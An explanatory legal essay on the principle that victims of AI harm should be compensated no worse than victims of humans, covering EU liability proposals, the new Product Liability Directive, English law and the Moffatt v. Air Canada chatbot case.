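# The No-Worse-Off Principle for People Harmed by Autonomous AI Actions

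## What it means for a victim of AI to be no worse off

The no-worse-off principle is a proposed rule for compensating people harmed by artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Under the rule, a victim should get at least as much compensation as if a human had caused the same harm, through a procedure at least as easy to use. "Parity" is a shorter name for it. Both names are descriptive labels that don't come from any particular text, and the idea has no single source. It appears in European resolutions and expert reports, laws on self-driving vehicles, court decisions, and recent scholarship on tort, the law of civil wrongs other than breaches of contract. Among scholars, Ayres and Balkin (2024) put it most plainly in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, writing that nobody should get "a reduced duty of care" by using an AI agent in place of a human one.

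An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages, making payments or running programs, without a person approving each step. A developer trains the model, a deployer offers the agent as part of a service, and a user gives it a task. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) observes that when an agent does damage, the user may not have fully chosen the harmful path and the developer may not have specifically foreseen it. The victim cannot sue the agent, so compensation has to come from a human or a company. Software is not a legal person and owns nothing that a court could seize, as the British Columbia Law Institute's *Report on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2024) explains at the start of its account of fault.

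To apply the principle, one imagines an otherwise identical case in which a human did what the AI did, and works out what the victim would receive in that case. This imagined case is called the human comparator.

### The rules that decide who pays

Most claims for accidental harm rest on negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. If a driver reading a text message knocks down a cyclist, the cyclist can sue for negligence. She has to prove that the driver owed her a duty of care, that he fell below the standard of care, that she suffered damage, and that his lapse caused it.

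In a civil case, the victim must show that her claim is more likely than not to be true, a standard called the balance of probabilities. For example, a diner who falls ill after a restaurant meal will lose if breakfast at home is just as likely to have caused the illness, however dirty the restaurant's kitchen was.

Under strict liability, a victim has to prove only the harm and its cause, not that the defendant was careless. Strict liability is rare in the common law. One example is the rule in *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an English case from 1868, which applies to landowners who use their land in an unusual and hazardous way. If a landowner keeps a large tank of chemicals and the chemicals escape, the landowner must pay for the damage, whatever precautions they took.

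Under vicarious liability, one party, usually an employer, is liable for a wrong that someone else committed while acting for it. If a bakery's van driver carelessly scrapes a parked car while making deliveries, the bakery must pay for the damage, even if it chose and trained the driver carefully. But the bakery is liable only if the driver did something wrong, and it may not be liable if the driver was on a private errand.

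Product liability falls on the producer of a defective product, such as a kettle whose faulty wiring starts a kitchen fire. European countries, including Britain, began introducing a strict form in the 1980s, partly because producers had become so remote from the people who used their goods. Canadian courts treat product liability as a branch of negligence.

Liability insurance often determines whether a victim who wins in court is actually paid. Few motorists could pay for lifelong nursing care for a pedestrian they have injured, but an insurer that collects premiums from many motorists can. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the law-reform body for England and Wales, warns that legal uncertainty about AI may make liability insurance harder to get, and that victims may go without help or need public money if there is no insurance.

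### Five points of comparison

A victim of AI can come off worse than the human comparator in several places:

1. Which losses count. Courts compensate broken bones and broken windows more readily than pure economic loss, which is money lost without injury to a person or damage to property.
2. What wrongdoing the victim must show. This may be carelessness, a guilty state of mind, a defect in a product, or nothing at all.
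3. How hard it is to prove.
4. Whether an identifiable and solvent party pays. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if its assets and insurance are too small to pay what a court awards.
5. How slow and costly the procedure is. Few people will spend £30,000 to recover £20,000.

Suppose a firm buys timber for £20,000, but its bookkeeper carelessly miscopies the account number and sends the money to a stranger, who disappears with it. The firm ordinarily still owes the supplier the price under their contract. The same is true if an AI agent makes the mistake, because the supplier is claiming a debt and doesn't need to prove that anybody was careless. The contract thus has the largely incidental effect of leaving the supplier no worse off with an AI agent than with a human bookkeeper, unless its terms shift the risk.

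In a second case, the supplier has no contract with the firm that makes the mistake. A builder buys the timber and leaves its payments to a separate accounts firm, which assures the supplier that it is handling the invoice. The firm's bookkeeper makes the same slip, and the builder goes bankrupt before it can pay again. The supplier's best remaining option is to sue the accounts firm for negligence.

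The loss is the same whether a person or an AI agent misdirected the money. It is pure economic loss, and English courts allow negligence claims for that only in limited circumstances, typically where the defendant has taken on some responsibility towards the claimant. The firm's assurance may count as taking on that responsibility. The kind of loss also matters for reform, because the American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a project to draw up principles for American courts, covers only bodily injury and property damage and so would not cover this loss.

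The two claims differ on wrongdoing. The human bookkeeper was careless, and the firm is liable for that. For the claim involving the agent, the best guide to English law is a legal statement that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert panel with government backing, published in July 2026. The panel concluded, as Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains, that a party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable, and an AI tool is not a person. The supplier must therefore show that the firm's people were careless, for example because they chose an unsuitable agent or let it pay any sum to any account without a check. If they tested the agent properly and set sensible limits, the negligence claim fails. Without a contract, harm that arises without fault typically "lies where it falls", in the words of Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability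 for AI harms*, which here means that the supplier bears the loss.

Two ways round this look unpromising. The first is to rely on a "non-delegable" duty, because whoever owes one is likely to be liable even if they were not negligent in using AI. The panel's examples are an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to treat patients safely, and a supplier waiting for an invoice to be paid is not in a similar position to an employee or a patient. The second is a product liability claim against the agent's developer. Strict product liability in England covers death, personal injury and damage to private property, and Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting of the statement, told the Law Gazette that it does not apply to pure software.

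A supplier could find it harder or easier to prove what went wrong when the mistake is an AI agent's rather than a bookkeeper's. A bookkeeper can explain a slip, or a colleague can at least see that two digits were swapped. Even an agent's developer may be unable to explain why it chose a particular account, and the companies that hold the available information treat it as a trade secret. But agents can keep logs, and Yao would have courts use the log of exchanges between the human and the AI as the main evidence of where things departed from what was authorised. A complete log might help the supplier more than a bookkeeper's memory would, if the supplier can get it.

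In the human case, the obvious defendant is the accounts firm, which is probably insured. In the AI case, the firm may blame the developer. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the taskforce thinks a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. The developer may be far richer than the firm, but it may also be abroad, and it will probably deny owing the supplier any duty. This also makes the claim more expensive to pursue. A £20,000 claim can justify the cost of arguing about a copying error, but hardly the cost of expert witnesses on machine learning and a dispute between several defendants over fault.

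### When nobody was careless

The supplier's second claim depends on finding human fault, which may not exist when an AI causes harm. Most current systems learn patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, and nobody can test them in every situation they will meet. The British Columbia Law Institute gives the example of a self-driving test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in 2018 on a route that the developer's vehicles had completed safely 50,000 times. The software switched between classifying the woman, who was walking a bicycle, as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. The test driver was also to blame, for looking at a phone, but fault would be much harder to establish if there had been no driver.

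The Law Commission gives the example of a household robot, thoroughly tested and compliant with every standard, that injures an infant while cleaning, for reasons nobody can discover. The makers might argue that the injury was not reasonably foreseeable, which would defeat a negligence claim. Much then depends on how broadly a court describes the risk. Huberman (2020), in *Tort Law, Corrective Justice and the Problem of Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, contrasts two British decisions to show how open this question is. In *Hughes v. Lord Advocate*, workers left an open manhole unattended with lamps beside it, and children who knocked a lamp in were burned in an explosion. Nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but burns were foreseeable, and that was enough for the claim to succeed. In *Doughty v. Turner*, a worker was burned after a cement cover fell into a cauldron of molten liquid. He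 lost because his burns came from an unforeseeable eruption rather than from splashing, which was foreseeable.

The British Columbia Law Institute feared that Canadian courts would seldom find an AI's unexpected behaviour foreseeable under the usual tests, which would leave its victims with less protection than the victims of human wrongdoers. It recommended that courts treat unpredictability itself as a known risk. The Law Commission is less worried, since in English law even a very small risk can be foreseeable and the exact mechanism need not be. But the claim would still fail, because the makers of the robot foresaw that it might hurt a child, took all reasonable precautions, and so breached no duty. The literature gives more attention to foreseeability, but breach is the decisive issue when the defendant has been careful.

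All this is a problem for the corrective-justice theory of tort law. On this theory, a court makes the person who did a wrong repair it for the person who suffered it, rather than simply moving money to someone in need. The wrong links the two people. Huberman sets out the argument that autonomous machines break this link, because if the harm is not legally attributable to any designer, manufacturer or user, the victim has no wrongdoer to hold responsible and bears the loss alone.

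Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, rejects the premise that AI causes harm by itself. Kim calls the harm "AI-mediated" because it results from human decisions about data, design and use, even when those decisions are spread over many people. In Kim's view, talk of autonomous machines makes courts and legislators more likely to stop looking for these decisions. Lavy similarly told the Law Gazette that in the real world someone has always decided to deploy the AI. He considers the gap in proving causation more theoretical than real.

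Kim is right that humans are involved, but they can cause harm between them without any of them doing wrong, and a negligence claim requires wrongdoing. Easier rules of proof would not remove that requirement. The British Columbia Law Institute would let courts infer the link between carelessness and harm where the system is too opaque for the victim to identify a particular lapse and the evidence as a whole does not show that the people behind it took reasonable care. That would help the supplier against a firm that kept no records of its testing, but a firm that can show it took care would still win.

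Closing the gap completely requires the court to examine the AI's conduct instead of the conduct of the people behind it. One proposal, which the British Columbia Law Institute discusses under the name "legal neutrality", would hold the AI's act to the standard of a reasonable human. If a competent bookkeeper would not have sent the money to that account, someone behind the agent pays. The test seems workable for misdirected invoices, and it gives the supplier exactly what a supplier harmed by a human would get. The institute's committee rejected it, reasoning that human reasonableness is no measure of non-human behaviour. Some AI errors are indeed so strange that there is no obvious human equivalent to compare them with.

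Strict liability is the other route. Huberman notes that it can fit corrective justice when an activity carries more risk than people ordinarily impose on one another, because the activity itself then counts as the wrong. Using an AI agent to pay invoices hardly carries that much risk, especially if the agent makes fewer mistakes than the bookkeeper did.

### The reasons for parity, and a first doubt

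The simplest reason for the principle is fairness between victims. The timber supplier did nothing different in the second case and had no say in whether the accounts firm used a person or an agent. According to the British Columbia Law Institute's summary of his case for strict liability, the American scholar David Vladeck thought that leaving an innocent victim with the loss violates basic fairness, even when nobody can explain the accident. The creators of the system can absorb the cost or spread it through their prices.

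A second reason is that if a bookkeeper's mistake costs the firm £20,000 and an agent's mistake costs it nothing, the firm has an incentive to replace the bookkeeper even if the agent makes mistakes just as often. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) adds that designers and operators could try to escape liability by pointing to an agent's autonomy, so the firm with the least control over its agents would have the best defence.

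*How to Count AIs* (2026) raises the objection that making a human pay for harm they could not practicably have prevented deters nothing and may seem unfair. But employers already pay for mistakes by staff whom they could not have supervised any better, so the objection, if sound, counts against vicarious liability in general. It also leaves out the decision to use an agent at all, which Ayres and Balkin expressly include among the choices that liability should influence. A firm that expects to pay for its agent's mistakes will think harder about whether to let the agent make payments.

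The third reason, public trust, has the least evidence behind it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report* that malfunctions, among other things, can "erode trust and impede adoption". People would probably tolerate AI agents more readily if they could count on compensation, but this is an inference, because the quoted claim is only about malfunctions.

The first doubt about parity is that it may set too low a standard. Many people harmed by other humans get nothing, because they cannot prove fault, the defendant has no money, or a lawyer would cost more than the claim is worth. The Law Commission makes this point in defence of existing law. It argues that because not every harm caused by humans leads to liability, a gap in liability for AI is not in itself a defect, and one has to ask whether the gap is unsatisfactory given what liability is for. But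 the same point can be used against parity. Suppose a fraudster sends the accounts firm a forged change of bank details that would deceive any careful bookkeeper. If a bookkeeper falls for it, the supplier has no negligence claim, and parity entitles the supplier to no more if an AI agent falls for it instead.

The words "at least" in the principle allow for better compensation than it requires. But paying more only to victims of AI would reverse the unfairness, since someone with the same injury caused by a human would then be worse off. A no-fault scheme such as New Zealand's, which compensates accident victims regardless of who was to blame, avoids this by changing what both victims receive.

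## The European Union's rule of functional equivalence and what became of it

The fullest official statement of parity comes from the European Union, where it began as a request from the European Parliament. Parliament generally cannot propose laws itself, but it can ask the European Commission, the Union's executive, to do so. Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) argued that existing law worked as long as a victim could trace the harm to a maker, owner or user who could have foreseen and avoided it, but that it would fail once robots made their own decisions. Whatever liability rule the Commission chose, Parliament wanted no limit on the type or amount of damages "on the sole grounds that damage is caused by a non-human agent".

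This was a narrow form of parity. It excluded damage to property and covered only what a successful claimant receives, not what she has to prove. A victim who could not show that a programmer had been careless would have received nothing, despite having a right to full damages in theory. The same resolution asked the Commission to consider limited liability for manufacturers, owners and users who pay into a compensation fund. That is hard to reconcile with the first request, because a limit that applies only to robots restricts damages on the ground that a robot did the harm.

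### The surgeon and the surgical robot

The Commission then appointed 16 independent experts to the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies. Their 2019 report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies*, contains 34 numbered findings, and finding 3(b) is the closest any official European text comes to the no-worse-off principle. In it, the experts criticise existing law because victims of new technologies may receive less compensation than victims in a "functionally equivalent situation" involving human conduct and conventional technology, or none at all. They called the underlying rule the principle of functional equivalence.

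The experts' main example is a hospital that uses an AI-driven surgical robot and takes every precaution. The robot malfunctions in a way nobody could have foreseen, for reasons unrelated to its condition on delivery, and injures a patient. If a surgeon employed by the hospital had made a comparable mistake, the hospital would have had to pay under vicarious liability. The experts thought it inconsistent for the patient to get nothing because the hospital had used a robot instead of a surgeon.

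As a remedy, Finding 18 proposes that an organisation using autonomous technology in place of a human helper should be liable to the same extent as it would be for the helper. The accounts firm that misdirected the payment for the timber would then be liable for its AI agent as it is for its bookkeeper, no matter how carefully it had tested the agent. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce reads English law as taking the opposite position.

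The finding extends each country's existing law to AI without improving it. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies acknowledged that vicarious liability varies between member states and left those differences in place. German tort law, for example, lets an employer escape liability for a helper whom it chose and supervised carefully. A German firm could therefore escape liability for an AI agent in the same way. The victim would be no worse off than someone harmed by a human helper, since neither would have a vicarious liability claim.

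Vicarious liability usually also requires that the helper did something wrong, so a court needs a standard for judging the robot. Under Finding 19, a court would judge it by the standard for human helpers until the technology outperforms them, and by the performance of comparable technology after that. The experts reached no final conclusion, however, and the choice of standard is still in dispute. Some cases are easy under either standard, such as a robot that makes a cut twice as long as a surgeon would have made.

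The experts recommended strict liability for machines that put the public at significant risk, such as vehicles, drones and delivery robots, which are heavy and fast enough to hurt strangers. If a robot carrying heavy parts leaves its factory and runs into a passer-by, the passer-by should not have to prove that anyone was at fault. Strict liability did not seem suitable for surgical robots, because they endanger few people and patients have other protection, such as a contract with the hospital. The experts also noted that strict liability typically covers only physical harm, so it would not help the timber supplier.

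### Logs, insurance and funds

Equal liability does little to help victims who cannot find out what the machine did. Under finding 20, producers would have to make a technology record its own operation if such records are typically essential for establishing what went wrong and the cost and side effects are proportionate. Self-driving cars meet this test because crashes are frequent and often serious, and the recording equipment would add little to the price of a car. An AI-equipped doll fails it because recording everything a child says to the doll would intrude on privacy more than it would help any claim. Under finding 21, logging must also comply with data protection law and the rules on trade secrets.

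Under finding 22, if the log is missing or the victim cannot get reasonable access to it, the court presumes whatever fact the log would have helped to prove, and the defendant has to disprove it. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies gives the example of two self-driving cars that exchange signals to decide which enters a lane first. They collide, and the owner of one refuses to give her car's data to the injured owner of the other. The court then presumes that the first owner's car told the other to go first and went ahead anyway. If her car never recorded the data, she still has to pay, but under finding 23 she can recover the money from the producer.

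The victim of a human driver can question the driver in court, and a log takes the place of that testimony. This need not be more than parity, then, even though a human driver keeps no log and does not lose a case for lack of one. The log is an imperfect replacement, because even if victims receive the data in readable form, as the experts wanted, a claim for a dented door will hardly cover the fee of someone who can interpret it.

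Findings 33 and 34 deal with defendants who cannot pay. Compulsory insurance becomes more suitable as the potential harm grows more frequent or severe, and as operators become less able to compensate victims themselves. The experts did not want it everywhere, because insurers with no record of past claims may refuse to cover a new technology, and a duty to insure would then keep it off the market. A cap on liability could make cover easier to obtain.

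Where insurance is compulsory, the experts also wanted a guarantee fund to pay for harm caused by unidentified or uninsured technology, as such funds already do for road accidents. The fund would help only people who have a valid claim and cannot collect on it, so the surgical patient would still need finding 18 to establish a claim. The experts did suggest one no-fault scheme, for people seriously injured through hacking. This was a parity argument, because public schemes already compensate victims of violent crime.

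### Parliament's draft regulation of 2020

The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) endorsed the principle and also asked the Commission for a regulation, a type of law that applies directly in every member state, with a complete draft attached. Members adopted the resolution by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. One of its guiding principles was that citizens should have the same level of protection whether or not an AI system caused the harm. The stated reason was to strengthen confidence in the technology. This is a weaker basis than fairness, because it would no longer apply if people came to trust AI without that guarantee.

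The draft divided AI systems into two groups. Systems that could cause significant harm at random would be listed as high-risk, and their operators would be strictly liable. An operator could be the person or business that runs the system and benefits from it, or a company that continuously supplies its data and essential technical support. Neither type of operator could avoid liability by proving that it had been careful or that the system had acted autonomously, and both would have to carry liability insurance.

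An operator would pay at most €2 million for death or injury, and at most €1 million for property damage or for significant immaterial harm that led to a verifiable economic loss. If one operation of a system harmed several people, they would share the maximum in proportion to their losses. For example, if a driverless delivery van on the list injured four pedestrians who each had losses of €1 million, each would receive €500,000.

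A careless human driver would ordinarily owe the pedestrians the full €4 million. The draft's list of preserved claims included contract and product liability but not ordinary negligence, so it is unclear whether the pedestrians could have sued the operator for the rest. If the human driver had been careful, a negligence claim would have brought them nothing, and the draft would have left them much better off. Many strict liability laws for activities under human control also have caps, and the draft's caps look less unusual beside those. Whether the draft achieved parity therefore depends on which human driver and which law it is compared with.

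AI systems not on the list would have remained under fault liability, but courts would have presumed that the operator was at fault. To escape liability, the operator would normally have had to prove that it had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed all available updates. The operator would also have had to pay if a hacker who had interfered with the system could not be traced or had no money.

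These rules would have helped many victims, but probably not the patient in the experts' example. The European Parliament contrasted high-risk systems with those used in hospital surgery, where the people affected have usually agreed to the system's use beforehand, so the surgical robot would probably have stayed off the high-risk list. The hospital would then have owed nothing under the draft, because it took every precaution and could prove it, and the patient would have had to rely on a contract with the hospital.

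### The AI Liability Directive and its withdrawal

The Commission did not take up Parliament's draft. In September 2022 it proposed two directives, laws that each member state has to write into national law. One revised the rules on product liability. The other, the European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022), covered fault-based claims that do not arise from a contract. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Artificial intelligence liability directive* (2023), it was meant to give victims of AI the same protection as victims of other technologies, so the comparison was no longer with a human surgeon.

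The proposal's main device was a presumption of causation. According to the European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022), a victim would have to show that someone was at fault for breaching an obligation relevant to the harm, and that a causal link with the AI's performance was reasonably likely. The court could then presume that the breach had caused the damage, unless the defendant proved otherwise, for example by identifying a different cause.

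Suppose the instructions for a delivery drone forbid flights in strong wind, but the operator flies it in a storm and it drops a parcel through a greenhouse roof. The greenhouse owner can show that the operator broke the instructions and that the wind plausibly caused the drone's error. She would not have to work out from the drone's software why it released the parcel at that moment.

Courts would also have gained the power to order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. If a defendant ignored the order, the court would presume that the defendant had breached its duty of care, much as in finding 22. The barrister McCormick (2022), in *New EU liability rules on AI*, described rebuttable presumptions as a "comparatively mild tool", which the Commission preferred to fully reversing the burden of proof because it wanted to balance the needs of victims and businesses.

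The proposal can fairly be called mild because claimants would still have had to prove fault, as the European Parliament's summary shows. The hospital in the experts' example breached no duty, so a court would have had no breach on which to base a presumption. The same is true of an accounts firm that tested its agent properly and set sensible limits.

Even this modest change was never adopted. Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary and urged the lead committee to propose rejecting it, according to the European Parliament's tracking page, *AI liability directive*. On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". The announcement followed a Paris summit at which US Vice President JD Vance had criticised the Union's approach to regulation. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy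 of a Fall* (2025) accepts that American opposition may have influenced the decision, but points out that the proposal's prospects were already poor. The formal notice of withdrawal appeared on 6 October 2025, as EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) records.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, defended the withdrawal by saying that the directive would have led to fragmented rules across member states, as reported in IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). Her objection has some merit, because each country would have attached the same presumption to a different law of fault. But those laws differ just as much without the directive. Each member state still decides for itself when an AI's user is at fault, how a victim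 proves it, and whether an organisation is liable for an AI agent as it would be for an employee. Neither of the Commission's proposals included Finding 18, which would have settled the last question.

### The Product Liability Directive

The proposal on product liability did become law. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive and makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm caused by defects in their products. It applies to products that first reach the market or enter commercial use after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May 2026 from 9 December. Products released earlier remain under the old rules.

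Software now counts as a product, even when it is not part of a machine. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists AI systems and software used over the internet among the products covered. The main exception is free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The Union is well ahead of England on this point, since strict product liability there does not cover pure software, according to the interpretation Lavy gave the Law Gazette.

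If the manufacturer is outside the Union, the victim can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If there is neither, the company that stores and ships the product is liable. If the victim cannot identify any of these firms, a distributor is liable unless it names one of them, or its own supplier, within a month. These rules suit a physical robot better than an AI service on a foreign website, which may have no importer and no company that stores or ships it.

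A business that only uses an AI system is not a manufacturer. It becomes one if it develops the system for its own use, presents it under its own name or trademark, or substantially modifies it and then puts it into service. The hospital and the accounts firm would normally fall outside the directive, and the victim would claim against the company that made the robot or the agent.

A product counts as defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, or than the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after release. The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier in two ways.

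The first is disclosure. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the defendant must disclose its relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can order the defendant to present this evidence in an easily understandable form and can take steps to keep trade secrets confidential.

The second is a set of presumptions, all of which the defendant may rebut:

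- The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
- It presumes that an established defect caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typical of that defect.
- If technical complexity or something similar makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, as long as the claimant shows that they are likely.

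The last presumption matters most in countries such as Germany, where a civil court normally has to be firmly convinced of a fact. It adds less where courts already decide on the balance of probabilities.

The European Union's directive adopts part of Finding 22. A manufacturer that withholds its logs faces a presumption of defect, as the experts wanted. But the directive does not itself require anyone to keep logs, and the duty to disclose covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". If a manufacturer never recorded anything, it has nothing to withhold, and the claimant would have to argue that the lack of records made proof excessively difficult, or that failing to keep them broke a safety rule in some other law.

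The surgical patient does better under this directive than under the 2020 draft or the abandoned 2022 proposal. The directive covers personal injury, and an obvious malfunction is enough for the court to presume a defect. The manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the robot went on the market. It loses that defence if the cause lies in software or updates under its control, which are the likely sources of a defect in an AI-driven robot.

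One remaining defence, the development risk defence, could defeat the patient's claim. A manufacturer is not liable if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The experts had recommended against allowing this defence for new digital technologies. It is harder to establish than ordinary care, because the test is what anyone could have known, not what this manufacturer knew. But a hospital that is vicariously liable for a surgeon's mistake has no equivalent defence, so in the hardest cases the patient could still be worse off with the robot.

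The directive reflects little of the experts' findings on insurance and funds. It does not require manufacturers to insure themselves. Member states may use compensation schemes, preferably funded without public money, for victims who get nothing because the liable company is insolvent or no longer exists.

### A burst pipe and a lost payment

Suppose a family in Budapest controls their heating with an AI agent that a commercial developer released in January 2027. During a hard frost the following winter, the agent turns the heating off while the family is away. The pipes burst, and the water ruins the floors and furniture. The family can claim because they are natural persons and they do not use the damaged property exclusively for professional purposes.

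They show the court that the heating went off on the coldest night of the year and that the agent controlled it, and ask for the agent's logs. If the court orders the developer to disclose the logs and the developer refuses, the court presumes that the agent was defective. Burst pipes are the kind of damage typically caused by a heating controller shutting down in a frost, so the court also presumes that the defect caused them. The developer can still win by proving, for instance, that the boiler had broken down on its own.

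If a neighbour looking after the house had turned the heating off, the family would normally have had to prove that the neighbour was careless, and the neighbour might not have been able to pay. The family is probably better off with the AI agent than with the neighbour.

The timber supplier, by contrast, cannot claim under the directive if it is a company, because only natural persons can. A sole trader would fail too, because the directive compensates only for death or injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that the victim does not use professionally. A payment that went to the wrong account is none of these. The same exclusion applies to a pensioner whose agent sends her savings to a stranger, because her loss is also purely economic. Agents that make payments and send messages are likely to cause many such losses, so the directive excludes much of the harm they can do.

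The supplier can still sue under national law, because the directive preserves claims on other grounds. French law has no general bar on recovering pure economic loss through a negligence claim, while German law allows it only in limited circumstances. In both countries the supplier would have to show that the accounts firm's own staff were at fault, or persuade a court to treat the agent like an employee.

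### How far the member states have got

Victims cannot rely fully on the new rules until their country has adopted them, because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to do so. The most detailed count of their progress is in *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), which the law firm Reed Smith published less than four months before the deadline. By then, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had adopted the rules. Twelve countries had draft legislation, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands the furthest along. Seven, including France, had taken only initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

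If Spain, for example, misses the deadline, a Spanish victim of a product released later that month would have to sue under the existing national law. Judges must interpret that law in line with the directive, but only as far as its wording allows.

The rules will also differ between countries that transpose the European Union's directive on time, although it generally forbids member states from setting stricter or more lenient rules. It leaves compensation for pain and suffering to national law and lets countries depart from the development risk defence. Finland will continue to exclude that defence, so the surgical patient would have a stronger claim there than in Germany, which keeps it for most products. Reed Smith also reports that Finland and Sweden have drafted a lower threshold for the presumption that applies when proof is excessively difficult. The directive does not expressly permit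 this, and the courts may have to decide whether it is lawful.

### Whether equivalence aims too low

All these measures fall short of functional equivalence in some cases. Bertolini (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for Parliament's legal affairs committee, argues that the aim itself is too modest. The study calls the principle "unquestionable" as a minimum but argues that lawmakers should try to do better. Engineers designing a new system aim to outperform existing ones, and Bertolini sees no reason for the law to settle for matching what it already does. If AI exposes weaknesses in liability law that have always burdened victims, copying that law for AI preserves them.

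Bertolini's best evidence is small claims. In one example, a faulty smart sensor leaves a family's air-conditioning running at full power while they are on holiday, running up a huge electricity bill and damaging the system. In another, a faulty sensor makes a self-driving car bump into the car in front, denting both. Nobody will pay an expert to find a sensor defect over a dented fender. Ordinary tort law deals with the dent when a human driver causes it, but as machines replace drivers, more of these cases will fall under product liability, which lawmakers designed for rarer and larger claims. Bertolini would make a single party strictly liable, whichever is best able to control and manage the risk, so that victims know at once whom to claim against. That party would differ between classes of technology.

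Bertolini was writing about the 1985 directive, which excluded property damage below €500. The new directive has no such threshold, but it does little for these victims. It doesn't cover the electricity bill, which is pure economic loss. It excludes damage to the air-conditioning if the air-conditioning's manufacturer built the sensor in, and it excludes the dent in the self-driving car because manufacturers do not have to pay for damage to the defective product itself. Only the owner of the other car has a claim, and it may still cost more to pursue than it is worth.

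The reply to Bertolini is that parity treats similar cases alike. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies used this argument to justify strict liability for dangerous machines, reasoning that "victims should be treated alike" when similar dangers have harmed them. If only the victims of self-driving cars could claim without proving fault, a motorist whose car was dented by a human driver would have good reason to feel cheated.

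Bertolini answers that specialised areas of law can serve as a testing ground. Once a solution has worked for AI, lawmakers can extend it to everyone. That would make the inequality temporary, but lawmakers often don't do it. One of Bertolini's examples of compensation without fault, a French law of 1985, still applies only to road accidents.

The reply is strongest where victims of humans already have a workable claim, because equal treatment then gives victims of AI something of value. It is much weaker for dents and electricity bills, where equal treatment may mean that neither victim recovers anything. The Product Liability Directive avoids part of the conflict by applying its presumptions to all defective products. A family whose pipes burst because of a faulty mechanical thermostat therefore gets the same help as the family in Budapest, but a family whose pipes burst because a neighbour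 turned the heating off does not.

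## Air Canada's chatbot and California's ban on blaming the AI

Even generous liability rules would not help a victim if a company could avoid liability by blaming the AI. Air Canada tried this kind of defense in a dispute over a bereavement fare, a discount for people traveling because a close relative has died.

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. On 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt went to the airline's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the lower rate by sending in a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it also linked to a page saying that the airline accepted no claims after travel. Moffatt bought a ticket for C$794.98 and, five days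 later, a return ticket for C$845.38.

The airline refused the refund. In February 2023, one of its employees admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that the chatbot had linked to the correct page. Air Canada then argued before the tribunal, without giving a reason, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". That phrase is Rivers's paraphrase, although press reports have attributed it to the airline.

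Rivers called the argument remarkable and rejected it. The chatbot was part of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. Moffatt therefore had a claim for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a misleading statement made carelessly, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss. The loss was purely economic, but the relationship between a company and its customer was enough to create the duty. Rivers also saw no reason a customer should have to check one part of a website against another.

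Moffatt received C$650.88, the difference between Rivers's total for the two tickets and the price of two bereavement fares. Interest and tribunal fees brought the full amount to C$812.02. The C$650.88 seems to be C$10 too low, because the two ticket prices add up to C$10 more than Rivers's total.

### If an employee had given the advice

If an employee had carelessly given Moffatt the same wrong advice by telephone, Air Canada would ordinarily have been vicariously liable for the same sum. Moffatt could have used the same procedure, which cost C$125 in fees and required no lawyer, although the decision came 15 months after the refund request. Air Canada's argument, taken literally, would have defeated this claim too, because it covered human representatives as well as chatbots.

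The chatbot's statement was probably easier to prove than a spoken one would have been, because Moffatt had a screenshot. Moffatt also telephoned the airline on the day of the first booking, and an employee said each fare would be about C$380. The tribunal had no evidence that the employee mentioned claims after travel. A customer misled in such a call might have only memory as evidence, unless the airline had recorded the call.

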